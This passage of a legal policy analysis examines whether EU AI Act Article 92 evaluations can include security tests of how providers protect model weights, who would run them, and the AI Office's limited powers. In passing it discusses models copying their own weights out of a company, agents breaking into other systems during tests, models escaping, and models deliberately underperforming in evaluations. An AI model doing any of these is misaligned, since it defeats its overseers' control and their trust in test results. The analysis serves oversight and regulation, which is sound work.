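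Pistillo proposes a broader way to cover unreleased models. Companies usually build an internal model into a system, such as a coding agent, before their staff use it. A company that makes this system available for its own use in the EU arguably puts it into service there. Under recital 97, the company has then also placed the system's model on the market. This would cover an American company whose staff in Dublin or Paris use the system. But Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear, and a company could try to avoid being covered by blocking access from its European offices.

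Article 55 probably doesn't apply to a model that only researchers in California use, for work that no current product depends on, because Article 2(1) requires a connection to the EU. This holds even if the model is the company's most capable. The Commission could cite the word "always" in recital 97 to argue otherwise, but a recital cannot override the articles. Pistillo finds the arguments for excluding internal models unpersuasive overall, but he still calls their coverage an open question. He also points out that excluding them could leave the most capable models with the least supervision.

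The AI Office might not know that an unreleased model exists. The European Commission's FAQ describes notification as a duty for models "to be placed on the EU market". The office might learn of an unreleased model from the Model Report on a product the company sells. In that report, a signatory must outline how it plans to develop the product's model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models, and that outline might mention an unreleased one.

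### An unreleased successor on the same servers

A company might store a released model and its unreleased successor on the same servers, run by the same administrators. The AI Office should first ask how the company made the successor. If engineers continued training the released model, the guidelines treat the two as one model, whatever the company calls the new version. On that view, the company already owes the successor the same protection as the released model. This partly answers a concern that Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised with Soares, that providers can tell regulators they have shut down one model and are using another.

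If the successor came from a new pre-training run, it is a separate model, and the arguments above about training and internal use apply to it. But Article 55 also requires the company to protect the released model's physical infrastructure, which in this case holds both models' weights. The Commission can ask who administers the servers, which networks they connect to, and what the logs show about unusual transfers. The company cannot refuse just because an exempt model is on the same machines. This conclusion is better supported than those in the other two cases because it does not depend on whether the Act covers unreleased models.

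The Commission has a weaker right to ask about safeguards that protect only the unreleased successor, such as separate encryption keys or a separate list of people who can export it. An official could still ask whether anyone on that list can also reach the released model. If the company moved the successor to separate servers, the Commission would usually have no basis for asking even that. The move might make the successor safer, but unless the Act covers unreleased models, the AI Office would have to rely on the company's own account of whether it did.

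## Can a model evaluation include security testing?

In the earlier example, a provider claimed that "no single employee can copy the full weights", but its records left open whether one of the six server administrators, acting alone, could copy the weights out of memory and off the network. The AI Office would need access to the servers to test this, and the Commission can demand that access only under Article 92, which covers model evaluations.

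It is unclear whether Article 92 covers security tests. The Act doesn't mention them, the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question, and the Commission is not known to have ordered any evaluation. Article 92 is probably best read as allowing the Commission to demand technical tests of the systems that host a model, but not to launch a surprise attack on the company.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

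In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

A security claim fits more easily under the compliance ground, which requires the Commission to ask for information first. The information it receives can be insufficient even if the provider has hidden nothing, as in the example.

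A provider would probably object that the Commission should ask more questions before demanding access. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued in its comments on the draft implementing rules that access to a model should be a last resort. Article 92 does not require this, but a provider could reasonably complain if the Commission had sent one vague request and then demanded an administrator's account. The complaint would be much weaker if the Commission had already obtained the access lists, logs and attack-exercise reports, because requesting more documents would not settle a question that nobody had investigated.

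Under the systemic risk ground, the AI Office could act faster because it does not have to request information first. But the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and a badly managed administrator account is not a capability. The AI Office could reply that theft makes a dangerous capability much more dangerous, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. The Code supports this reply, since it treats security as a way to reduce systemic risk.

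On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, though it does not need the Board's consent. Officials from all 27 member states may therefore learn of an evaluation before the provider does, which is a problem for a test that depends on surprise.

The Commission can then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets customers' software send requests to a model. The Commission's request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risks.

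### How much access can the Commission demand?

Article 92 leaves the details of access to an implementing act, a set of rules that the European Commission adopts to apply a law. The Commission's Implementing Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power to evaluate models took effect.

Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation requires each decision requesting access to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. Access may include a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with the model. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation lets the Commission ask for more. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate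 evaluation.

The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Testing whether an administrator can steal the weights almost certainly requires an administrator's account, whereas measuring a model's knowledge of chemistry does not. Article 2 would therefore support a security test if security is a permissible objective, which depends on Article 92.

The Commission published a draft of these rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The draft already covered weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected early to employee-level access as "an inconsistent,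 provider-dependent standard" and proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead.

AI & Partners is right that the standard varies between companies. A company that lets hundreds of engineers read its weights could have to let evaluators read them too, while a company with stricter internal access might have to give evaluators much less. But this is useful for a security test, because evaluators want to know what employees can access.

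BSA (2026), which represents business software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to delete the references to source code, weights and employee-level access. It argued that weights are a prime target for thieves and that the Code does not require providers to give them to outside evaluators. This objection is serious when evaluators want the weights to study the model, but weaker for a security test, because testers can use a decoy file of the same size instead.

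Uuk (2026) wrote *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He welcomed the list of access types, which he thought clarified Article 92 and would reduce the risk of long legal battles. He also asked for access to versions of a model without its safeguards, so that evaluators could see its full capabilities.

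The adopted text kept every type of access that BSA wanted to delete. The requirement that access be appropriate to the objectives seems to be a concession to BSA, which had complained that the draft did not link access to an evaluation's purpose. This requirement is weaker than the "necessary and proportionate" test that AI & Partners wanted. Other changes favour the Commission. The adopted text states that employee-level access is not the upper limit and lets the Commission set minimum technical requirements. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft required access to be provided in "a timely and effective manner". The adopted text requires it without undue delay and within the Commission's time limit.

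The comments from BSA, CCIA Europe and Uuk don't discuss whether evaluators could test a provider's defences against theft. Uuk wants access to weights and infrastructure mainly because a model might deliberately perform badly in a test, which evaluators may not be able to detect through an API. The drafting history therefore shows that the Commission wanted deep access, but gives little indication of whether it wanted that access for security testing.

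### The narrow reading: an evaluation studies the model

The case against security testing starts with the wording of Article 92, which lets the AI Office evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and lets the Commission request access to that model. Administrators' accounts, storage alarms and data-centre locks are not part of a model in the usual sense.

The Act also uses the term "model evaluation" in Article 55(1)(a), which requires providers to evaluate their own models, including through adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks. Cybersecurity is a separate duty, in Article 55(1)(d). If the term means the same in Article 92, an evaluation under that article studies how a model behaves when people use or misuse it. Article 55(1)(d) mentions physical infrastructure, but Article 92 does not, so a provider could argue that the legislators left it out on purpose.

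BSA made the related argument in its comments that Article 92 provides for access to the model, not to third parties' infrastructure, and called the article "an evaluation power, not an intervention power".

The words "infrastructure used for hosting" in the Commission's Implementing Regulation cannot settle whether a model evaluation can include security testing, because an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it. The Court of Justice held this in a 2014 judgment about EURES, the EU's job-search network. CCIA Europe used the same principle to object to a different part of the draft, on emergency measures. If Article 92 covers only a model's behaviour, the Commission can demand access to hosting infrastructure only to study that behaviour, for example to confirm that evaluators are testing the same version that customers use.

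The Implementing Regulation's minimum technical requirements also fit this reading. They can cover latency (the delay before the model answers) and throughput (how many requests it can handle at once), which matter when evaluators want to put thousands of questions to a model but not when they want to find out who can steal it.

### The broad reading: an evaluation assesses compliance

The case for security testing starts with Article 92, under which one purpose of an evaluation is "to assess compliance of the provider with obligations under this Regulation". This wording covers what the provider does as well as how the model behaves, and it does not exclude any obligation. One of those obligations is to secure the model and its physical infrastructure.

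On the narrow reading, the Commission would have almost no way to investigate further when a provider gave insufficient information about its security, because questioning a model cannot reveal whether an administrator can copy its weights. But Article 92 exists partly for cases where information is insufficient, and EU courts generally prefer interpretations that give a provision practical effect.

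A provider could reply that an evaluation can't assess every obligation. For example, experiments on a model would show little about whether the provider has published a good summary of its training data. "Obligations" might therefore mean only those that can be checked from a model's behaviour. This is a reasonable reply, but it is weaker for security than for documentation, because Article 55(1)(d) requires protection for the model itself. Evaluating a model could plausibly include examining how well its provider protects it.

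The wording on access also supports the Commission's reading. BSA itself described "further appropriate technical means and tools" as deliberately open-ended, although it added that the purpose must be to evaluate the model. The explicit reference to source code shows that the legislators expected evaluators to do more than ask questions and score the answers. A committee of member states' representatives also gave a favourable opinion on the Implementing Regulation, including its reference to hosting infrastructure. The opinion does not bind the Court, but it shows that others share the Commission's broad reading of Article 92.

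The argument from purpose is hard to reject, so an evaluation can probably address the security duty, but the wording still limits the methods it can use. The Commission can request access to a model by technical means, which would naturally include the servers, accounts and software through which somebody could reach the weights. A real thief might also pick a lock or deceive a receptionist, but it would be much harder to read the wording as covering those methods.

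Even on the narrow reading, evaluators should be allowed to test whether a model can copy its own weights out of the company. The Code counts a model that does this as an insider threat. The test would cover the model's behaviour as well as the provider's security, because the model has to attempt the copying and its success depends on the network around it. Evaluators could run the model in a copy of the provider's environment, with decoy weights, and see whether it gets them out. The AI Office would have an obvious reason to ask for this test after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

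### Which tests does the text support?

The table lists this containment test first, then four tests of the claim about employees. The tests are ordered from strongest to weakest legal basis.

| Test | What it could show | Support in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Containment test: the model tries to get decoy weights out | Whether an AI model can get past the controls | Good, even on the narrow reading |
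| Configuration review: evaluators read the settings on the real systems | Whether the controls are switched on, and for whom | Good on the broad reading |
| Alarm test: evaluators move a decoy file | Whether the company notices a suspicious transfer | Fairly good on the broad reading |
| Supervised attempt: an evaluator with an administrator's access tries to remove decoy weights | Whether one administrator could do it alone | Arguable |
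| Unannounced attack exercise: testers start outside the company, and its defenders do not know | Whether the controls and staff together stop a realistic attack | Poor, unless the provider agrees |

A configuration review is close to what the Commission can already do with a request for information, except that evaluators look at the systems themselves instead of files the provider has selected. For example, they might find that confidential computing, which shields the weights in memory from administrators, is switched on everywhere except on one group of older servers, even though the company's policy requires it on all servers.

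The review shows that one control is missing on those servers, but it does not show that the claim is false, because limits on outgoing data might still stop an administrator who had copied the weights from memory. A provider that accepted only the narrow reading could refuse the review on the grounds that settings are not model behaviour. Refusing would be risky, though, since the Implementing Regulation explicitly mentions hosting infrastructure and a review causes very little disruption.

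In an alarm test, evaluators move a decoy file from one of the provider's older servers to a machine that the provider does not manage. Suppose the security team receives an alert after four minutes and blocks the account 15 minutes later. The alarm works on this route, but whether it works fast enough depends on how much data can leave in 19 minutes, which evaluators can measure. Article 92 complicates the test because it requires the provider to give access but not to take part in experiments. The evaluators would therefore have to move the file themselves, and the provider would have to treat the decoy like real weights.

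The supervised attempt would most directly test the claim that no single employee can copy the weights. An evaluator gets an account like those of the six administrators and has two weeks to get decoy weights off the network. An engineer from the company watches and can stop the test if it threatens the service. If the evaluator succeeds without help, the claim is false. A failed attempt would prove less, because an administrator who has worked there for five years knows the systems better than the evaluator and can wait much longer for a good opportunity.

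The provider's best legal argument would be that a right to employee-level access doesn't include a right to try to exceed it. The provider would say that it has given its administrators access to the servers but has given no one permission to remove the weights, so an evaluator who tries to remove them is asking for more than "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission could reply that it is requesting only an administrator's account, and that the evaluation consists of trying to misuse it. It could add that employee-level access isn't the upper limit on what it can request.

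The Commission probably has the better argument if the test uses decoy weights on a server without customers. Its position would be weaker if the test could interrupt a live service, because BSA's distinction between evaluation and intervention is strongest there. BSA had asked the Commission to replace "modify" with "inspect" in the draft's wording on system state, and the Commission did not. But the adopted wording covers changes made during interaction with the model, and does not clearly authorise evaluators to make unrestricted changes to the surrounding network.

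The company could configure a separate test server more carefully than its other servers. The evaluators should therefore choose which existing server the company takes out of service for the test, and compare its settings with those of the rest. The duty to avoid constraints that materially impede an evaluation gives them a good basis for insisting on this.

In an unannounced attack exercise, testers would start without any access. They might try to get in through the internet, through a supplier or by deceiving an employee with a message. This would be the most realistic of the tests, and the closest to the Code's description of ten professionals with several months and €1 million. But Article 92 covers access that the provider grants on request, and the request must state its purpose and reasons, so the Commission cannot order such an exercise without telling the company.

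The Commission could tell only a few of the provider's managers about the test and ask them to keep it secret from the security team, as banks do in the attack exercises that EU financial rules require. It might try to make secrecy one of the "conditions" in its access decision. This would stretch the meaning of that word, because those conditions govern how the provider grants access, while the testers in this exercise should start without it. The exercise would also involve deceiving employees, whom Article 92 mentions only as the company's authorised representatives.

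A provider could still agree to such an exercise, perhaps because a good result would make its Model Report more credible. Without that agreement, the Commission would have to rely on reports of exercises the provider had already commissioned.

### When a cloud company owns the servers

The provider in the example so far can open its own systems to evaluators, but this is less simple for a provider that rents its servers from a cloud company. A rented server is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical computer with other virtual machines. The provider controls what happens inside its virtual machine, while the cloud company controls the physical computer and the building.

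BSA warned that a provider may lack the contractual or legal authority to grant access to infrastructure it doesn't own. It also said that a provider may run one model on several cloud platforms at once, making it unclear which infrastructure the Commission means. BSA proposed limiting access to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and creating a separate procedure for the Commission to approach cloud companies directly.

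The adopted regulation contains neither proposal. A decision could therefore require access to a data centre that the provider has no right to open. The provider would have to ask the cloud company, which has no duty under Article 92 to agree. A court would be unlikely to uphold a fine against a provider that had genuinely tried and failed to get permission.

Most of the tests in the table could go ahead without special consent from the cloud company. Large cloud companies generally let customers test the security of the systems they rent, within published rules. They usually don't allow tests of the underlying shared systems, where testing could affect other customers. Evaluators could therefore use one of the six administrators' accounts, review the provider's settings and move a decoy file, as long as they stayed within the provider's part of the system.

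They could not test whether one of the cloud company's technicians could copy the weights. If "employee" in the claim covers only the provider's own staff, the claim might pass every test even if a technician could copy them. The AI Office could ask the provider what access its contract allows the technicians and whether the provider has a right to test that access. If the provider has neither technical protection against the technicians nor any right to check on them, that is relevant to whether its security is adequate, although it does not prove that a technician could take the weights.

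The problem is smaller for a provider such as Google, which runs its models largely in its own data centres. The AI Office may therefore be able to test Google's physical infrastructure more thoroughly than that of a smaller company that uses someone else's data centres.

### Could the testers break the law?

Trying to get around a computer's security can be a crime. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if neither the owner nor another right holder has authorised it and national law does not permit it.

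Professional testers usually avoid this problem by getting written permission that specifies which systems they can attack, when and how. According to its recitals, the directive does not impose criminal liability on, for example, someone whom a company assigns to test its security. If the provider authorises evaluators to use an administrator's account and try to remove decoy weights, the same reasoning should protect them.

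It is less clear whether a Commission decision could replace that permission. A decision under Article 92 orders the provider to grant access. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it, but Article 92 does not let evaluators take access without the provider's consent. An expert who broke in relying only on the decision would be taking a serious personal risk.

The cloud company's permission matters here too. An evaluator who gets from the provider's virtual machine into the physical computer underneath has entered the cloud company's system, which the provider cannot authorise. The permission would have to require the evaluator to stop at that boundary, even though a real attacker would continue.

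Many of the largest developers also keep servers in the United States, where the main federal law on computer intrusion prohibits access without authorisation. The law exempts lawfully authorised investigations by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not those by European regulators. An expert in Brussels would therefore need the owner's consent to test a server in Virginia, even if European law allowed the test.

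Criminal law is thus only a small obstacle to a configuration review, since the provider has given evaluators access to the settings they examine. It requires careful paperwork for an alarm test or a supervised attempt. For an unannounced attack from outside, it requires the provider's consent and usually that of any supplier whose systems the testers might enter.

### No known evaluation so far

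The Commission has probably not yet used Article 92. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December 2026 that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against the companies in December or January, but such proceedings are separate from an evaluation.

The spokesperson's statement covers only those two companies. There is no public sign of an evaluation of any other provider, but one could take place without public knowledge because the Implementing Regulation does not require the Commission to announce evaluations or publish their results. Uuk had asked for published summaries of evaluation findings, but the adopted text does not provide for them.

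If the Commission finds the two companies' replies insufficient, it will have met the main condition for evaluating their compliance. Its October questions were about models that escaped during testing, so a containment test would be the natural next step.

The AI Office is already looking into more intrusive ways to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announced an online workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

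An embedded evaluator would be well placed to test the claim about employees, because they could learn how administrators actually work before trying to get around the controls. The workshop's list of possible access includes monitoring systems and incident records, which are both useful for checking security. But the announcement describes embedded evaluations as a way to assess systemic risks and does not mention theft of weights or attack exercises. Article 92 provides for access to a model but not to staff or documents, so at least part of the arrangement would need the provider's agreement or separate requests for information.

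The announcement invites experts to suggest which systemic risks embedded evaluations would assess best and to propose their own approaches. Security specialists could propose a supervised attempt to copy decoy weights, and the AI Office would then have to consider whether such a test belongs in a model evaluation.

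## Who would carry out the tests?

A supervised attempt to steal decoy weights requires people who know how to break into a large company's systems. They could be the Commission's own officials or independent experts it appoints under Article 92. The law regulates the choice of experts closely, mainly to keep out people who depend on AI companies.

### Three ways to appoint an expert

Under its Implementing Regulation, the European Commission by default finds testers through a public call for expressions of interest, which sets out the selection criteria. It may put suitable applicants on a standing list and later choose from that list without a new selection procedure. This would save time in an urgent case if the original call covered the right skills, but a call written for people who measure what models can do would attract few people who know how to break into networks.

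The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. This is probably the fastest route, but it may not produce a team. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, members serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their responsibilities. Most have other jobs, and appointing them doesn't give the Commission their colleagues or their employers' tools. The European Commission's (2025) call for panel members also provided for a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not appointed to the panel, but direct appointment covers only sitting members.

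The third route is procurement, in which the Commission buys the evaluation as a service under the EU's financial rules. It suits a security test best because a contract can specify the size of the team, its tools and how many weeks it works. A tender can take months, though, so the Commission would need a contract in place before it knew which AI provider it wanted to test.

### How independent is independent enough?

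Article 92 of the EU AI Act requires any experts the Commission appoints to meet the criteria for the scientific panel. Under Article 68, these include expertise in AI and independence from any provider of AI systems or models.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider contracts with "the provider concerned or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months, so a contract with Google counts even if the evaluation concerns OpenAI. Experts must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and remain independent throughout their appointment.

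The Commission must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert carried out for it, but it does not explain whether these count for or against the expert. The expert might have come to rely on the Commission's business, but so few people have experience that treating it as a drawback would make qualified experts harder to find.

A provider can submit "reasoned observations" if it believes an appointed expert fails the criteria. The Commission may end the appointment only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that failure, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The provider could still raise the matter in court if the evaluation led to a fine, which gives the Commission a reason to choose experts carefully.

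### Evaluators who already work inside AI companies

The people best prepared for this work often have agreements with the companies they would examine. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

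An evaluator who has worked inside a company for months may know which administrator accounts matter and which rules staff ignore when they are in a hurry. An outsider with two weeks would spend much of that time finding out. But the company granted this access and could presumably decline to renew it, so even an unpaid evaluator who expects to need it next year has a reason to be lenient. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the Commission would have to consider those ties before appointing it to examine either company. Goodfire has a financial tie to Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

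The Implementing Regulation does not automatically bar any of these bodies. It requires the Commission to weigh their contracts, and the Commission might reasonably conclude that an unpaid agreement with strong publication rights leaves an evaluator independent enough. That conclusion would be harder to reach about a body that earns a large share of its income from providers. But independence is a condition, so the Commission cannot appoint a body that lacks it, even if nobody else has the skills.

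The European Commission prohibits panel members from working for a provider or having a contractual relationship with one during their term, but only where this "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The rule applies to individual members, while access agreements are usually between organisations. The Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked as a researcher at METR. The Commission must consider an expert's ties again when it appoints them to an evaluation, so panel membership would not settle whether either could evaluate OpenAI.

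If the panel sends the AI Office an alert about a model, and the Commission then appoints a panel member who voted for the alert to evaluate that model, the provider could also argue that the member has already made up their mind. The panel's rules address a related problem by requiring the Commission to check whether an evaluation would compromise a member's current panel work, and to reassign that work if so.

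The AI Office is developing more detailed criteria for outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, including financial and managerial independence. According to the Commission's invitation, the workshop concerned the evaluators that providers engage under the Code, not the experts the Commission appoints itself. The January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations may discuss cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, according to the Commission. If the AI Office demanded such safeguards from providers' evaluators, it would find it awkward to accept weaker ones from its own evaluators.

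### Would a professional hacker qualify?

The commercial market for attack exercises is much larger than the field of AI evaluation. Security companies regularly test European banks this way, and few have agreements like METR's with AI developers. The Commission could hire one of these companies, but they fit the criteria in Article 68 poorly.

One obstacle is the requirement for "particular expertise" in the field of AI. Someone who has spent 20 years testing banks' security may have none, although stealing model weights from a server is much like stealing any other large file. The Commission could argue that the security of AI models belongs to the field of AI, and it lists "provider cybersecurity" among the panel's areas of expertise. A team of both security and AI experts would be safer legally and probably better at the job, since someone on it needs to know where weights sit in memory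 and what a compressed copy looks like.

The other obstacle is that the experts must be independent from providers of AI systems as well as providers of models. Many security companies now sell products that use AI to detect intruders, which makes them providers of AI systems. Read literally, the requirement to be independent from "any provider" would exclude these companies. The Commission would presumably apply a more sensible test and ask whether the company has a stake in the result. Lawyers for the provider being tested could still cite the literal reading, so the Commission should address it in the tender.

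### What the AI Office has in-house

The Commission can avoid these rules by using its own officials. Published staff counts for the AI Office's safety unit range from 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) to over 40, the figure Virkkunen gave the European Parliament.

Neither figure shows how many people work on information security. Virkkunen's remark that many of the staff have a background in cybersecurity is encouraging, but at an AI regulator "cybersecurity" can mean testing whether a model can help attack other people's computers or checking whether anyone can steal the model. The skills overlap, but an official running hacking tests on a model is not checking how well the provider protects it.

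The AI Office also filled its senior technical posts late. The post of head of AI safety was vacant from June 2024, when the office began work, until Matthieu Delescluse was appointed (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy. The European Commission announced the appointment of the office's lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, as enforcement began. Abate, who is also a member of the scientific panel, works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, a field closer to model behaviour than to defending data centres.

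In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's budget at €46.5 million, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started with £100 million, more than twice as much. The gap in testing capacity is probably even wider, because the AI Office also has to promote robotics and AI in health care. Transformer also reported that the office hires only EU citizens, which shrinks its pool of candidates, and that at least two of its staff moved to the British institute that year.

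Contractors can fill some of the gaps. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety. The contracts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence (attacks that models might carry out or assist), harmful manipulation, socio-technical risks, and software for evaluating AI agents. None covered testing how well providers protect their weights, so an attack exercise would probably need a separate contract.

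### Who on the panel knows about security?

The panel has 60 members, the maximum its rules allow, and most work in universities. The European Commission appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and 49 of those on the Commission's list are. This quota limits how many British and American evaluators the Commission can appoint directly. The Implementing Regulation sets no such quota for experts chosen through a call or a tender.

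The panel has some security expertise. Vincent Lenders has led the Swiss defence ministry's cyber research campus, and Haralambos Mouratidis is a professor who specialises in designing secure systems. Several other members study attacks on AI models, such as inputs that make a model ignore its instructions. They could judge whether a test was well designed and whether a provider's explanation of the result made sense. That is valuable, but carrying out a test is different work, such as spending two weeks trying to get past a company's controls.

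Provider security does not seem to be an early priority for the panel either. According to the European Commission, the panel's November meeting discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. "Cyber risk" might include the theft of a model's weights, but in the Commission's work on AI safety, the term more often refers to the harm a model can do to others.

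### Could ENISA or national agencies help?

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, as Pisonero Hernández reported. It mainly advises, coordinates and organises exercises, and it has no general power to inspect private companies. It could still help the AI Office write precise questions, plan a configuration review or judge a tender for testers, without the Commission having to appoint it as an independent expert.

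If the Commission wanted to appoint ENISA, it would have to consider the agency's own ties to AI providers. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. This is a much weaker tie than a paid contract, but it shows how hard it is to find expertise in advanced AI with no connection to a provider.

National cybersecurity agencies, such as ANSSI in France and the BSI in Germany, employ people to test networks. The simplest way to use them would be secondment, in which a member state lends an official to the Commission for a few years. The official would work as part of the AI Office's staff, so the rules on appointing independent experts would not apply.

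Providers might object to an official because of who employs them. Some national agencies have close links to intelligence services, and Spain's National Cryptologic Centre is part of one. A company trying to keep its weights from foreign governments has a fair reason to hesitate before giving such an official an administrator's account. Providers may also suspect commercial motives. France's public investment bank holds a stake in Mistral, so American providers could question whether a French official should test their defences. The AI Office could reduce both problems by using decoy weights and teams drawn from several countries.

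### How many people would be enough?

According to Christoph, the AI policy think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for its enforcement work, and recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not give the calculation behind this figure, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

Even so, current staffing falls far short. Soares reported that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 72 people between them in July 2026. Some of them work on other parts of the Act. If the EU funded all 38 posts the Commission has proposed, and the AI Office assigned every one to these two units, they would have 110 people.

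Together with the AI safety organisations The Future Society and CeSIA, Pour Demain was also behind the November 2026 open letter calling for the capacity to verify providers' claims. Uuk lists two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who joined them. The letter also urged the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Fines depend on verification, because the AI Office would struggle to justify fining a provider over a claim it could not check.

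For testing security claims, having a few people with the right skills may matter more than the total number of staff. Suppose a supervised attempt takes four people three months, including preparation and the report. Two teams of four specialists could then complete eight attempts a year, enough to cover most of the leading providers. These assumptions are rough, and one dispute over access could take up a team's whole quarter. But eight specialists are only about a fifth of the posts the Commission has already requested.

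## Can the AI Office inspect premises, as other EU regulators can?

Commission officials need permission from the provider of a general-purpose AI model to inspect its server halls or question its engineers about who can log in. The Commission has stronger powers when it suspects companies of fixing prices. Its officials can then arrive at the companies' offices without warning, copy files, question employees and seal rooms. It has similar powers over the largest online platforms.

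### What Articles 88 to 94 leave out

The seven articles of the AI Act that set out the Commission's powers over model providers do not mention entering a building, sealing a room or interviewing an employee. Their headings, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, cover enforcement, monitoring, alerts from the scientific panel, requests for information, evaluations, measures and procedural rights. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the Commission has powers to inspect premises and interview employees under the EU's two main laws on large technology platforms, but under the AI Act it has them only when it acts as a market surveillance authority (a body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law).

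Article 89 lets the AI Office take "necessary actions" to monitor compliance, but this probably doesn't include inspecting premises. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), a case about a competition inspection, the Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in a company's private activities. When EU legislators want officials to enter premises, they normally specify who may enter, what they may copy and when a judge must approve.

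Article 94 also suggests that the Commission cannot inspect model providers' premises. It gives providers the procedural rights in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance. The regulation also lists investigative powers, including entry to premises, but Article 94 does not apply them to model providers.

A provider that refuses officials entry therefore commits no separate offence, though it can be fined for withholding information or access to its model. It may still invite officials in, perhaps to show that it has nothing to hide, but the data centre's staff will have had time to prepare for the visit.

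### Does "internal access" come close?

For a model evaluation, the Commission can demand "internal access" and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Implementing Regulation doesn't define internal access. In practice, evaluators could end up working on the provider's premises, because a provider worried about protecting its weights may prefer that they use a terminal in its own secure room rather than connect from Brussels.

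Once there, evaluators could read the servers' live settings and see which accounts have access. For evidence stored on the machines that run the model, this could be as good as an inspection, or better, since the evaluators would have more time and would understand what they were seeing.

But evaluators on the provider's premises would be there to use the model. The provider would know when they were coming and could decide which room they worked in. Article 92 does not oblige individual engineers to answer the evaluators' questions, and it gives the evaluators no right to read staff emails or the contract with the security guards. The Commission might argue that the "levels of access" employees have include entry to the server hall, but that would be a stretch, because Article 92 provides for access to the model by technical means.

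### How other EU regulators get in

Five other EU regimes are useful comparisons. One is competition law, enforced under Regulation 1/2003. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates how the largest digital companies deal with competitors and customers, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to withstand technology failures and cyberattacks. NIS2, a directive that member states implement through their own laws, covers the cybersecurity of companies and public bodies in important sectors.

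| Law | Who may enter | Must the company have notice? | Is security itself tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models (Articles 88–94) | Nobody, unless the provider agrees | No inspection power | Possibly, in a model evaluation |
| AI Act, systems built on a provider's own model (Article 75a) | AI Office officials, or national authorities on their behalf | No | Possibly, where the system has a security duty |
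| Competition law (Articles 19–21) | Commission officials and people they authorise | No | No |
| DMA (Articles 22–23) | Commission officials, with auditors or experts | No | No |
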